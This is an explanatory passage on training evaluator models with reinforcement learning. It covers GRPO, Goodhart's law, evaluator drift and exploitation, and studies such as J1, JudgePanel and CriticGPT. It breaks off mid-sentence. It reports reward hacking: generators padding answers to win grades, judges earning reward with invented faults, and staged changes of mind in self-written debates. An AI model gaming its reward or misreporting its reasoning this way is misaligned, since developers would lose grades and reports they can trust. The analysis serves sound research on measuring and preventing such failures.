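# Training evaluator models with reinforcement learning, and the risks of over-optimisation

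## Evaluator models and the two places where over-optimisation occurs

An evaluator is a language model that grades the output of another language model, the generator. Developers use evaluators because simple programs can check arithmetic or test code but can't judge many other outputs, such as medical advice, and paying people to read every answer is slow and expensive. Since about 2025, researchers have also trained evaluators with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns a higher numerical reward. This often makes evaluators more accurate, but it risks over-optimisation, in which training raises a score so far that it no longer reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Over-optimisation can occur while the evaluator is training, and again when a generator trains on the evaluator's grades.

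### A graded answer and its uses

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) gives a typical example. A question describes a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because rapid full correction is risky. A language model turned this reference answer into a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading. The two essential criteria, out of seven, are applying the formula correctly and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. The others include showing the steps, using the patient's data and warning about overcorrection.

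A different language model, GPT-4o mini, then grades the generator's answer. In one version of the method, it checks each criterion separately, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Essential criteria count 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9, so this rubric adds up to 5.3. An answer that recommends 400 milliequivalents but meets every criterion except the dose scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81, though a doctor might well fail it outright.

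A developer can average grades like that 0.81 over many questions to get a benchmark result, or use them as a safety filter by withholding answers graded below a minimum. The grade can also serve as a reward in training, which is how Gunjal and colleagues used it. Their generator, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made the higher-graded answers more likely.

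These uses often overlap. GPT-4o mini supplied the training reward and also scored the finished generators on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. The best rubric method beat training on plain 1-to-10 grades there by a relative margin of up to 31%. Some of that gain could come from features that GPT-4o mini overrates, although physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics. A 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is harder to explain that way. *MatrixReward* (2026) used one judge both to reward a generator and to score it on all four benchmarks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that reusing the same family of judge creates "a circular test", and recommends an unrelated judge, a held-out set of human grades or a check that a program can run.

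### Types of evaluator and forms of grading

Evaluators have different names depending on what they output, though the names overlap in practice and one model can fill several roles. A judge returns a verdict or a score. A critic describes the faults of an output in words. A verifier decides whether an answer or a proof is correct, and a guard model labels content as safe or unsafe, usually by applying written safety rules. In older work on reinforcement learning, "critic" means a network that predicts future reward from a half-finished output. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes that network from the reward model, which grades complete responses.

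Grading can be pointwise, where the evaluator scores one output alone, or pairwise, where it chooses the better of two. Pairwise grading suits questions where quality is easier to compare than to measure, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of outputs, and the order of the two answers can affect the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested this order effect by swapping pairs of similar answers. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. This was a hard test, because even people could not always tell the answers apart. Pointwise grading avoids the order effect, but it can miss small differences, and its scores may shift when a developer changes the judge model.

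Evaluators also differ in whether they write anything before they grade. A scalar reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers usually fit it to human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)),

where R is the model's score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A generative evaluator writes an analysis first, and a program extracts the grade from the text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, point out a practical consequence. A scalar model gives the same response the same number every time, while a generative evaluator can produce several different analyses, whose scores a developer can add up.

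Writing out its reasoning can also help an evaluator grade more accurately. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, showing the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Prompting it to reason step by step reduced the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced them to 3. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but the result helps explain why researchers moved towards evaluators that reason in text.

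Scalar reward models came first, as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shen and colleagues trace RLHF from work on human preferences in 2017, through text continuation and summarisation in 2019 and 2020, to the standard recipe for chat assistants in 2022. In that recipe, developers fine-tune a model on human demonstrations, train a reward model on human comparisons, and then optimise the fine-tuned model against the reward model. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues showed that a general chat model could act as a judge with only a prompt. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. From 2025 researchers trained such judges with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter judge this way, and Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges of 8 and 70 billion parameters in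 *J1*.

### How reinforcement learning changes a model

Both the judges of 2025 and the medical generator trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The model first produces a group of different outputs for the same prompt. A reward function, which may be a rule or an evaluator, gives each output a number. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how the output compares with the rest of its group:

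advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training raises the probability of tokens (word pieces) in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in outputs with a negative one, then repeats with new outputs. Earlier methods needed a second large network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory but requires many outputs per prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*).

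Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward, as Shen and colleagues note, so a difference of one hundredth in grade can affect training as strongly as a large difference in quality. Four answers graded 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and four answers graded 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 have exactly the same advantages. This matters when the evaluator is imperfect, because such a small difference may reflect only the evaluator's bias or noise.

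Most recipes add a penalty that holds the model near its starting point. The quantity that training maximises becomes

average reward − β × KL(trained model, reference model).

The KL divergence compares the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training, assign to each output. It is zero when the probabilities are identical, and it grows as the trained model concentrates on outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). PPO, the older RLHF method, subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the training loss (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 textbook).

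The penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation, on the reasoning that a reward model is most reliable on outputs like those it has seen, but it does not correct the grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found in its experiments that a KL penalty brought no measurable improvement in true quality at a given distance from the starting model. The reference model can also change during training. When *DeepSeekMath* trained in several rounds, it reset the reference model to the current model at the start of each round, so the penalty limited how far the model moved in each round but not in total.

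### Goodhart's law

Over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) credits the idea to the economist Charles Goodhart and to later work by Manheim and Garrabrant. The paper treats it as the common explanation for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the grading rather than by doing better work.

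*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as a gap between the true objective, which is what the developers want but nobody can observe directly, and the proxy reward, which training uses in its place. A constant gap would do no harm under GRPO, since subtracting the group mean removes it. The gap does harm when it varies between answers so that the proxy ranks a worse answer above a better one. Early in training, answers with a high proxy reward are usually good. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features can dominate the grade.

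*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that a reward signal tends to displace the true goal when a model can learn the signal and satisfying it is easier than doing the real task. The medical rubric shows how training might therefore find the flaw instead of the better answer. A one-sentence warning about overcorrection earns 0.9, only 0.1 less than the right dose, which requires medical knowledge.

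Flaws of this kind exist before any generator trains against them. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each one with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. Training can produce similar padding without anyone designing it, because if a few of a generator's sampled answers happen to repeat themselves and receive higher grades, GRPO will make repetition more common.

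### Evaluator drift and evaluator exploitation

An evaluator can over-optimise its own reward while GRPO is training it, which can be called evaluator drift. The reward usually depends on whether the evaluator's verdict matches a gold label, the grade that a study treats as true, which may come from people, a rule-based check or a stronger model. When Liu and colleagues trained their judge on sets of responses, it received +1 for giving the highest score to the response with the best label, and −1 otherwise. A judge that picks the right response receives the same +1 whether it found the real error or invented one. Liu and colleagues saw a related problem before reinforcement learning, when they were collecting examples for an initial round of fine-tuning. They sometimes put the correct choice in the prompt, and some of the resulting critiques took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.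 They took this as a reason to add reinforcement learning, and used a larger KL penalty to avoid severe biases.

Evaluator exploitation is over-optimisation by a generator against an evaluator, which often stays fixed while the generator changes. Typically, the generator's rewards from the training judge keep rising while its rewards from a separate gold-standard judge begin to fall. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports this pattern in generators trained against ordinary judges, which do not reason before grading. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the same pattern for any imperfect proxy that is optimised far enough.

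Either failure can occur without the other. A prompted judge that has never been trained to grade can still overrate padded answers, and a generator can exploit that. A guard model can drift during its own training even if developers use it only as a filter, not as a reward. The two failures also need different tests. Comparing an evaluator with gold labels on a fixed set of outputs can reveal drift, but exploitation may appear only in the outputs of a generator that has trained against the evaluator.

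Drift can also lead to exploitation. Suppose a judge trains on pairs of medical answers in which the better answer nearly always warns about a risk. Looking for a warning then predicts the gold label almost as well as checking the dose, and is easier to learn, so training favours analyses that focus on warnings. The judge does well on held-out pairs from the same source because the better answers there also tend to contain warnings. A developer then uses the judge to reward a generator. Among 16 answers to a question, those with warnings tend to score above the group mean, so warnings become more common whether or not the dose is correct. Eventually almost every answer contains a warning, and warnings no longer distinguish good advice from bad.

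The developer can retrain the judge on the generator's latest outputs. *DeepSeekMath* tried this with its reward model, mixing in 10% of older data, because an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise a generator that has since changed. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that such mutual adaptation often stabilises shared blind spots instead of removing them, but they don't present this as a measured result. Whether retraining helps depends largely on where the new labels come from. In *DeepSeekMath*, they depended on whether a mathematical answer was correct, which a rule could check. Medical advice has no such rule, and if the new labels come from another model that also overrates warnings, retraining will reinforce the judge's mistake.

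## Training judges on verdicts and scores

A program cannot check whether medical advice is good, but it can check whether a judge picked the better of two pieces of advice if somebody has already established which is better. Reinforcement learning for judges depends on this check. The judge reads a question and two answers, writes an analysis and finishes with a verdict of "A" or "B". The reward function compares only the verdict with the gold label, so grading becomes a task with a checkable answer, like a mathematics problem.

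The difficulty is then getting labels, since paying people to make thousands of careful comparisons is expensive. For J1, Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta instead created pairs of answers in which they knew in advance which one was worse.

### J1's training pairs

J1's training set contains about 22,000 pairs. Around 5,000 are built from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. A language model attempts each problem, and an attempt that ends in the wrong answer becomes the worse response in a pair.

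The other 17,000 start from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, where most prompts have no known answer. A language model rewrites the user's instruction into a similar but different one and answers the new instruction well. That answer becomes the worse response to the original. In one example, the original prompt describes a table, a bag and a box in a line, with three statements about their order that contradict each other. The rewritten prompt changes the statements so that they are consistent. A good response to the rewritten prompt concludes that the arrangement is possible, which is wrong for the original.

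This method needs few resources, but it produces a particular kind of bad answer. The worse response in the example misquotes the user's statements, so a judge could identify it by comparing the quotations with the prompt, without solving the puzzle. Real chat answers are often bad in other ways, such as being vague or getting a fact slightly wrong.

### Verdict rewards and position bias

J1's main reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Each pair of answers appears twice in the same training batch, once in each order, because judges often favour an answer for its position. A judge that always picks the first answer, regardless of quality, is right in only one of the two orders, so it gets half the available reward.

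Whitehouse and colleagues therefore tested a consistency reward, which gives 1 only if the judge evaluates the pair correctly in both answer orders. A judge that always picks the first answer gets 0. A judge that guesses at random averages 0.25, and one that is right 80% of the time, independently in each order, averages 0.64.

GRPO turns these rewards into training signals by comparing several gradings of the same pair. If two of eight gradings have the correct verdict, the mean reward is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.46, so each correct grading has an advantage of about +1.62 and each wrong one about −0.54. The earlier example with four grades used the population standard deviation, which would give +1.73 and −0.58 here. J1 used groups of five.

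Every token in a correct grading receives the same advantage of +1.62, including any sentence that describes a nonexistent fault. A judge that guesses between two answers is also right half the time, whereas a model that guesses the answer to a mathematics problem is almost always wrong. When the judge guesses correctly, GRPO reinforces whatever analysis came before the guess.

The formula has another weakness when a judge strongly favours one position. If the judge picks the first answer every time it grades a pair, all the gradings in one order get a reward of 1 and all those in the other order get 0. The rewards within each group are identical, so all the advantages are zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

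Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, addressed position bias by changing how GRPO forms its groups. Their method splits the gradings of a pair between the two orders and calculates two advantages for each grading:

advantage = (reward − mean over both orders) / standard deviation over both orders + (reward − mean within this order) / standard deviation within this order.

With four gradings in each order, the judge that always picks the first answer gets rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The second term is still zero, but the first is about +0.94 for gradings in one order and −0.94 in the other. Training now makes "A" less likely where "A" is wrong. The method needs no extra gradings because it only divides the existing ones between the two orders. Xu and colleagues kept the second term because using the first alone could reduce performance.

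The researchers designed the method after finding that judges, even those already trained with reinforcement learning, reverse their verdicts more often on harder questions when the order of the answers is swapped. They interpret the reversals as random guessing. A fixed preference for one position would also produce them, and in either case the content of the answers isn't deciding the verdict. Their 7-billion-parameter judge beat GPT-4o by 6.7% on a set of reasoning benchmarks.

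J1's tests suggest that training a judge on both orders of a pair isn't always enough to make its verdicts consistent. On pairs of answers with known correctness, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model changed its verdict with the order in 44.1% of cases. Training on one random order per pair reduced this to 36.7%, and training on both orders gave almost the same figure, 36.8%. Adding the consistency reward reduced it to 28.7%. With that reward, the share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, but its single-order accuracy fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%. Single-order accuracy alone would therefore have made the reward look harmful. J1's main results for this model size match those of the judge trained on both orders without the consistency reward.

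### Rewards for numerical scores

Many uses of a judge require a score for a single answer. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise judge without collecting scores from people. The judge scored each answer in a pair of answers from 0 to 10 without seeing the other. If the better answer received the higher score, both gradings earned a reward of 1.

The 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge gave both answers the same score in 13.7% of pairs, while the pairwise version changed its verdict in 21.9% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. The pointwise judge was right in 65.0% of cases. The pairwise judge was right in both orders in 61.2% of cases, and in a single order in 72.9%. Averaging 32 scores for each answer raised the pointwise judge's accuracy to 74.8%, presumably in part because averages rarely tie, but this requires 32 times as many grading runs.

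The reward for ordering two scores correctly depends only on which score is higher. If people rated two answers 7 and 8, a judge earns the full reward whether it scores them 1 and 10 or 7.0 and 7.1. A developer who wants to withhold every answer that scores below 5 can't rely on such a judge, because its training didn't tie a score of 5 to any particular level of quality.

A squared-error reward would fix the scale. It subtracts the square of the distance between the judge's score and the label:

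reward = −(score − label)².

This formula adds no penalty for putting two answers in the wrong order. If the correct scores are 7 and 8, a judge that gives 8 and 7 loses 1 point on each answer, the same as a judge that gives 8 and 9 and gets the order right. The formula also favours hedging. A judge that can't tell whether an answer deserves a 2 or an 8 loses 9 points by answering 5, but would lose 18 on average by choosing either. Training therefore pushes an unsure judge's scores towards the middle, where they are least useful for choosing between answers.

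Published judges have been trained with several rules that fall between these two. Liu and colleagues rewarded their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, based only on which response in a set it scored highest. The order of the other responses did not affect the reward, but a tie for first place counted as a failure. When the judge was given only one response, its score had to match the label exactly, so a slightly wrong score was penalised as much as a very wrong one.

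In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to give both a verdict and a rating, from 1 to 3, of how much better the winner is. The judge earned 1 for the right verdict and lost 0.5 for breaking the required format. Another term in the reward measured the distance between the judge's rating and the labelled one, and this term needs a negative weight for closer ratings to earn more. They kept the scale short because the model tended to push its ratings towards the extremes during training.

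| Reward | Rule | What a judge can get wrong cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 1 if the choice matches the label, otherwise 0 | The reasons, and how much better the winner is |
| Consistency | 1 if the choice is right in both orders, otherwise 0 | The same, but position bias now costs reward |
| Order of two scores | 1 if the better answer scores higher, otherwise 0 | The size of the gap and the meaning of each score |
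| Highest score in a set | +1 if the best response has the single highest score, otherwise −1 | The order of all the other responses |
| Squared error | −(score − label)² | The order of two answers of similar quality |

None of these rules checks the analysis that comes before the grade.

### J1's results

J1 is best compared with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same 22,000 pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO collects good and bad outputs in advance and makes the good ones more likely, whereas GRPO samples new outputs from the model as it changes. The table gives accuracy in percent. PPE combines human preferences between chatbot answers with pairs of answers whose correctness is known. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs on chat, safety and reasoning. JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs, and a judge must choose correctly with the two answers shown in both orders.

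| Judge | PPE | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, with a prompt only | 65.8 | 85.4 | 48.6 |
| EvalPlanner, 70B (DPO) | 67.9 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| J1, 70B (GRPO) | 69.6 | 93.3 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, with a prompt only | 66.5 | 90.9 | 70.8 |
| J1, 32B (GRPO) | 71.8 | 93.6 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with a prompt only | 72.3 | 90.6 | 68.9 |
| o3, with a prompt only | 72.1 | 86.4 | 75.7 |

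At 70 billion parameters, reinforcement learning beat DPO by 1.7 points on PPE and 3.4 on JudgeBench. It brought no gain on RewardBench, even though Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version of J1 to keep, which should have favoured J1. The JudgeBench gain is about 12 pairs out of 350. PPE has more than 20,000 pairs, so the gain there is unlikely to come from the choice of questions, but it could still come from chance differences between training runs.

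In another J1 experiment, Whitehouse and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter judge a negative reward for wrong verdicts. Because GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, replacing a reward of 0 with −1 should leave every advantage unchanged, but the judge's average over five benchmarks fell from 61.8 to 60.4. Its JudgeBench score rose by 2.9 points, while its score on a small test of following instructions fell by 6.3. If nothing else changed between the two runs, differences of one or two points between judges are weak evidence about the training method.

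The gains over the starting models are much larger, but they shrink as the starting model improves. J1 training raised the average score across five benchmarks by 13.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 10.7 points for the 70-billion-parameter one and 3.5 points for Qwen3-32B, which already reasons at length before answering. On JudgeBench, Qwen3-32B gained only 0.6 points, or about two pairs. DeepSeek-R1, which was not trained as a judge, scored 8.9 points higher than the 70-billion-parameter J1 on that benchmark.

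J1's written analyses often state criteria, work out a reference answer and then compare both responses with it. In one example, J1 compared two solutions to a problem that asked for the total of the sums of every pair of different numbers from 1 to 6. It first calculated the answer as 105, because the numbers add up to 21 and each appears in five pairs, and then assessed the solutions. Whitehouse and colleagues present these habits as learned, but their prompt already asked for criteria, a detailed comparison and, where helpful, a reference answer. Training may therefore have improved how well J1 does these things more than it taught J1 to do them.

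### Choosing the criteria

Reference answers help when one answer is correct. When a judge compares two stories, its verdict may depend on whether it values originality over accuracy, and a reward for the verdict alone gives it little guidance on how to weigh those qualities.

Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-GRM write its own criteria, which they call principles, before grading each question. A preliminary experiment with the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma-2 shows why this might help. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, Gemma-2 scored 59.1% without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. It scored 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o, after the researchers kept only those that led to grades matching the gold label. A judge in real use has no gold label to filter with, so 68.0% is closer to an upper limit than to a result a developer could expect.

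Human annotators often write down why they prefer one answer, but ordinary verdict training does not use these explanations. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses them through self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. The uninformed copy writes a grading and both copies process it, but only the informed copy has the annotator's explanation in its prompt. At each token, training moves the uninformed copy's probabilities towards the informed copy's. The judge therefore receives guidance at the point where it names a criterion, instead of a single reward for the whole text. In a sample of gradings, the words that name and define criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but accounted for 44.4% of the difference between the two copies.

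The explanation sometimes makes the informed copy settle on one word, such as "correctness", and sometimes makes it less certain, so that it considers criteria the uninformed copy had dismissed. When grading two stories, the uninformed copy gave "originality" a probability of 83%, while the informed copy, given an explanation that the annotator cared about checkable facts, spread its probability over words such as "correctness" and "fidelity". Hong and colleagues suspected that learning single words encourages memorisation, so they ignored the 70% of tokens at which the explanation had most increased certainty and trained on the rest.

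For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, this method scored 80.5% on chat comparisons, against 74.1% for a judge trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation. On factual accuracy it scored 79.2% against 71.8%. The advantage disappeared on tasks where one answer is clearly correct. The two methods tied on one mathematics test, at about 95.6%, and Dr. GRPO scored higher on the other, by 87.4% to 84.2%. Dr. GRPO also did better on one of the two safety tests. Only the self-distilled judge had access to the annotators' explanations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. It does show that the explanations contain information that verdict labels alone don't convey.

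Hong and colleagues also had the judges pick the best of eight pieces of creative writing through pairwise contests. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared each winner with a reference text. The self-distilled judge's choices won 63.2% of these comparisons, and the Dr. GRPO judge's won 55.6%. No generator was trained on the judges' grades, so the test measures how well the judges select among ordinary answers, not among answers optimised to exploit their errors.

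### Combining several rewards

Another way to guide the analysis is to reward parts of it directly. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write a discussion among several imaginary evaluators. They first had a group of large models discuss pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. They kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human label, and fine-tuned the smaller model to imitate them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using four rewards, one each for the outcome and the discussion's quality, efficiency and format.

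The outcome reward gives 1.0 for a correct final verdict and partial credit for some wrong ones: 0.7 if most of the judge's imaginary evaluators were right just before the verdict, 0.5 if most were right at the start, and 0.3 if any one of them was. The discussion reward gives 1.0 when all the evaluators agree from the start and are right, so that no discussion is needed. If they hold a discussion, it gives 1.0 when at least one evaluator changes position and the final verdict is correct, but only 0.3 when nobody changes position, even if the verdict is correct.

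These rules give the model more feedback than a single letter does, but they also create new ways to earn reward. One model writes all the parts, so whenever it writes a discussion it can stage a change of mind. This raises the discussion reward for a correct verdict from 0.3 to 1.0 without improving the verdict. Qian and colleagues checked for empty debate and report that 91.0% of position changes on RewardBench were constructive, meaning they led to correct answers. But the judge's overall accuracy on that benchmark was 91.3%, so position changes preceded correct verdicts about as often as expected if they made no difference.

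The four rewards also need weights. The model mastered the format after about 50 training steps, while the outcome reward kept improving for much longer. Qian and colleagues calculated a separate advantage for each reward before adding the advantages together. They also raised the weight of any reward whose average was below a target and lowered the weight of those above it. The judge scored 89.5% on RewardBench after imitation alone. Ordinary GRPO with fixed weights reduced that to 87.5%, while the full method raised it to 91.3%. Removing any one of the discussion, efficiency or format rewards left the judge slightly worse on this benchmark than it had been before reinforcement learning.

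### What reinforcement learning adds

JudgePanel's results separate the gains from imitation and reinforcement learning. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors and avoid being swayed by attractive style, the starting model scored 72.3%. Imitating the discussions raised this to 83.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 87.5%. Imitation supplied about three quarters of the total gain on RM-Bench and about two thirds on RewardBench.

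Think-J shows a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on 707 carefully chosen pairs, with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This step alone raised Llama-3-8B's RewardBench score from 68.8% to 76.5%. They then compared ways of continuing the training on the same human preference data. The results below are for one of their two datasets.

| Training method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
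|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no reasoning | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the 707 examples | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuning on verdicts alone | 54.6 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning on correct analyses | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 83.9 | 77.3 |
| Think-J | 84.1 | 85.3 |

Think-J came first in both columns, but by only 0.2 points over the scalar model for Llama and 1.8 points over verdict fine-tuning for Qwen. The comparison also slightly favours Think-J, because Huang and colleagues trained one version with GRPO and another with an offline method related to DPO, then reported whichever did better. On the reasoning part of the benchmark, the scalar model based on Llama scored 91.8%, against 77.8% for Think-J. However, Think-J did well overall with both models, while each of the simpler methods did poorly with at least one.

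Reinforcement learning may help because it also uses negative examples. Fine-tuning on correct analyses shows a judge only successful examples, while GRPO also lowers the probability of the judge's own analyses that ended in a wrong verdict. Huang and colleagues attribute the weak results of fine-tuning on correct analyses to this lack of negative examples. DPO uses them too, which may explain why the gap between J1 and EvalPlanner is small at 70 billion parameters. The gap was wider at 8 billion, where J1 averaged 61.9 across five benchmarks and EvalPlanner averaged 56.2.

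Reinforcement learning has worked less well without a good starting point. *JudgeLRM* (2025) was an early attempt to train judges with GRPO. Its judges beat ones trained by supervised fine-tuning, but Xu and colleagues note that its evaluation covered only two benchmarks, neither of which tested reasoning. When Qian and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM on RewardBench, it scored 76.3%, below the 78.8% of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chat model of the same size. They concluded that reinforcement learning needs good supervised training first. In one experiment that used judges as rewards, distillation from a stronger judge mattered more than reinforcement learning.

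The evidence supports a modest benefit from reinforcement learning, usually a few points, once a judge has learned to write useful analyses. The benefit is larger for small models and for questions with a clear correct answer.

### Trained judges and general models

A developer could also skip this training and prompt a strong general model to grade. The best trained judges score about as well as the general models of 2025. The 32-billion-parameter J1 averaged 80.8 over its five benchmarks, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 78.4 and o3 at 77.4, though o3 beat it on JudgeBench by more than four points. Hong and colleagues' best judge averaged 82.5 over two benchmarks, between DeepSeek-R1 at 80.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.5, though it beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.2 points on one of them, RM-Bench.

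Specialised training doesn't guarantee that a judge will outperform a general reasoning model. Qian and colleagues tested eight existing judges with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and a general reasoning model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had a better average rank than all of them. Only JudgePanel ranked higher. Its JudgeBench score of 74.5% isn't comparable with J1's 71.4%, because Qian and colleagues used 620 pairs and required the right verdict in only one order of the responses. When they required it in both orders, JudgePanel scored 68.0%.

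None of these comparisons includes a general model released in 2026, and general models have improved a great deal since DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Hong and colleagues used newer general models in their own work, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing rubrics and Claude Sonnet 5 deciding which creative writing was better.

The clearer advantage of a trained judge is that it is smaller and faster. JudgePanel has 14 billion parameters and graded 100 pairs in 1.5 minutes. The group of large models it learned from had 260 billion parameters in total and took 2.9 minutes, though it scored 94.5% on RewardBench, about three points more than JudgePanel. The time saved adds up when a judge has to grade every answer that a generator produces during training.

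## Training critics and verifiers to identify errors

A judge rewarded only for its verdict can earn that reward even when its reasons are wrong. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often right verdicts come with wrong reasons. Experts checked 888 university-level proofs written by language models and recorded where each invalid proof went wrong. General models then checked the same proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. The figure fell to 55.1% when a rejection also had to agree with the experts about the error, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons. The average drop across all the models tested was 12.3 percentage points.

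An evaluator's wrong reasons do little harm if a developer only wants to count valid proofs, but more if somebody acts on them, for example by rewriting a sound step or searching for a bug that isn't there. Critics and verifiers therefore need training to identify faults correctly as well as assign grades. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) learned from bugs that people had planted and could recognise when a critique identified them. DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025) used a second evaluator to check whether reported faults existed.

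### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT to help the contractors who grade ChatGPT's answers for RLHF. The critic, a model from the GPT-4 family, takes a question and an answer containing code, and outputs quoted passages of the code with a comment on each. In one example, the user asks for a function that opens only files inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT points out that a file in a similarly named folder would also pass. It also lists other issues and overstates their seriousness.

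To produce most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They tested the altered code on an existing critic, aiming for bugs that it would miss in at least one of three attempts. Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description. For each critique, they recorded whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it reported a fake problem, and how good it was overall.

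The rest of the training was standard RLHF. McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used PPO to train the critic against it.

The inserted bug gives the contractor one thing to look for in every critique. Without such a bug, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse. But the inserted bug doesn't help the contractor judge a critique's other claims. If a critique identifies the bug but adds a false warning about an unfamiliar Python library, the contractor may miss the error and rate the critique highly, and the reward model will be trained on that rating.

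McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on naturally occurring errors that earlier contractors had found in ChatGPT's answers. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's almost exactly as often. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues think the human critics lost mainly because they made fewer comments, and say that some people could surely outperform the models.

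McAleese and colleagues tested models of several sizes on inserted bugs and estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many as CriticGPT did. This estimate, which they call a naive extrapolation, applies to the kind of bug that CriticGPT had trained on. On naturally occurring errors, CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT unless the researchers added a search procedure. It had become more cautious and tended to omit types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. It had also received less training than ChatGPT.

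In an experiment on competition programming, an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors choose the working program from a pair. They had 20 minutes and could not run either program. The problems were so hard that ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a working solution, whereas the critic wrote only one critique of each program.

### Bugs caught and bugs invented

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

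Their search procedure lets a developer choose the balance without retraining the critic. It makes the critic begin a quotation, so that the critic has to pick a passage and comment on it. It samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and extends each of those in four new ways. After four rounds there are 28 critiques (4 + 8 + 8 + 8), and the procedure selects the one with the highest value of

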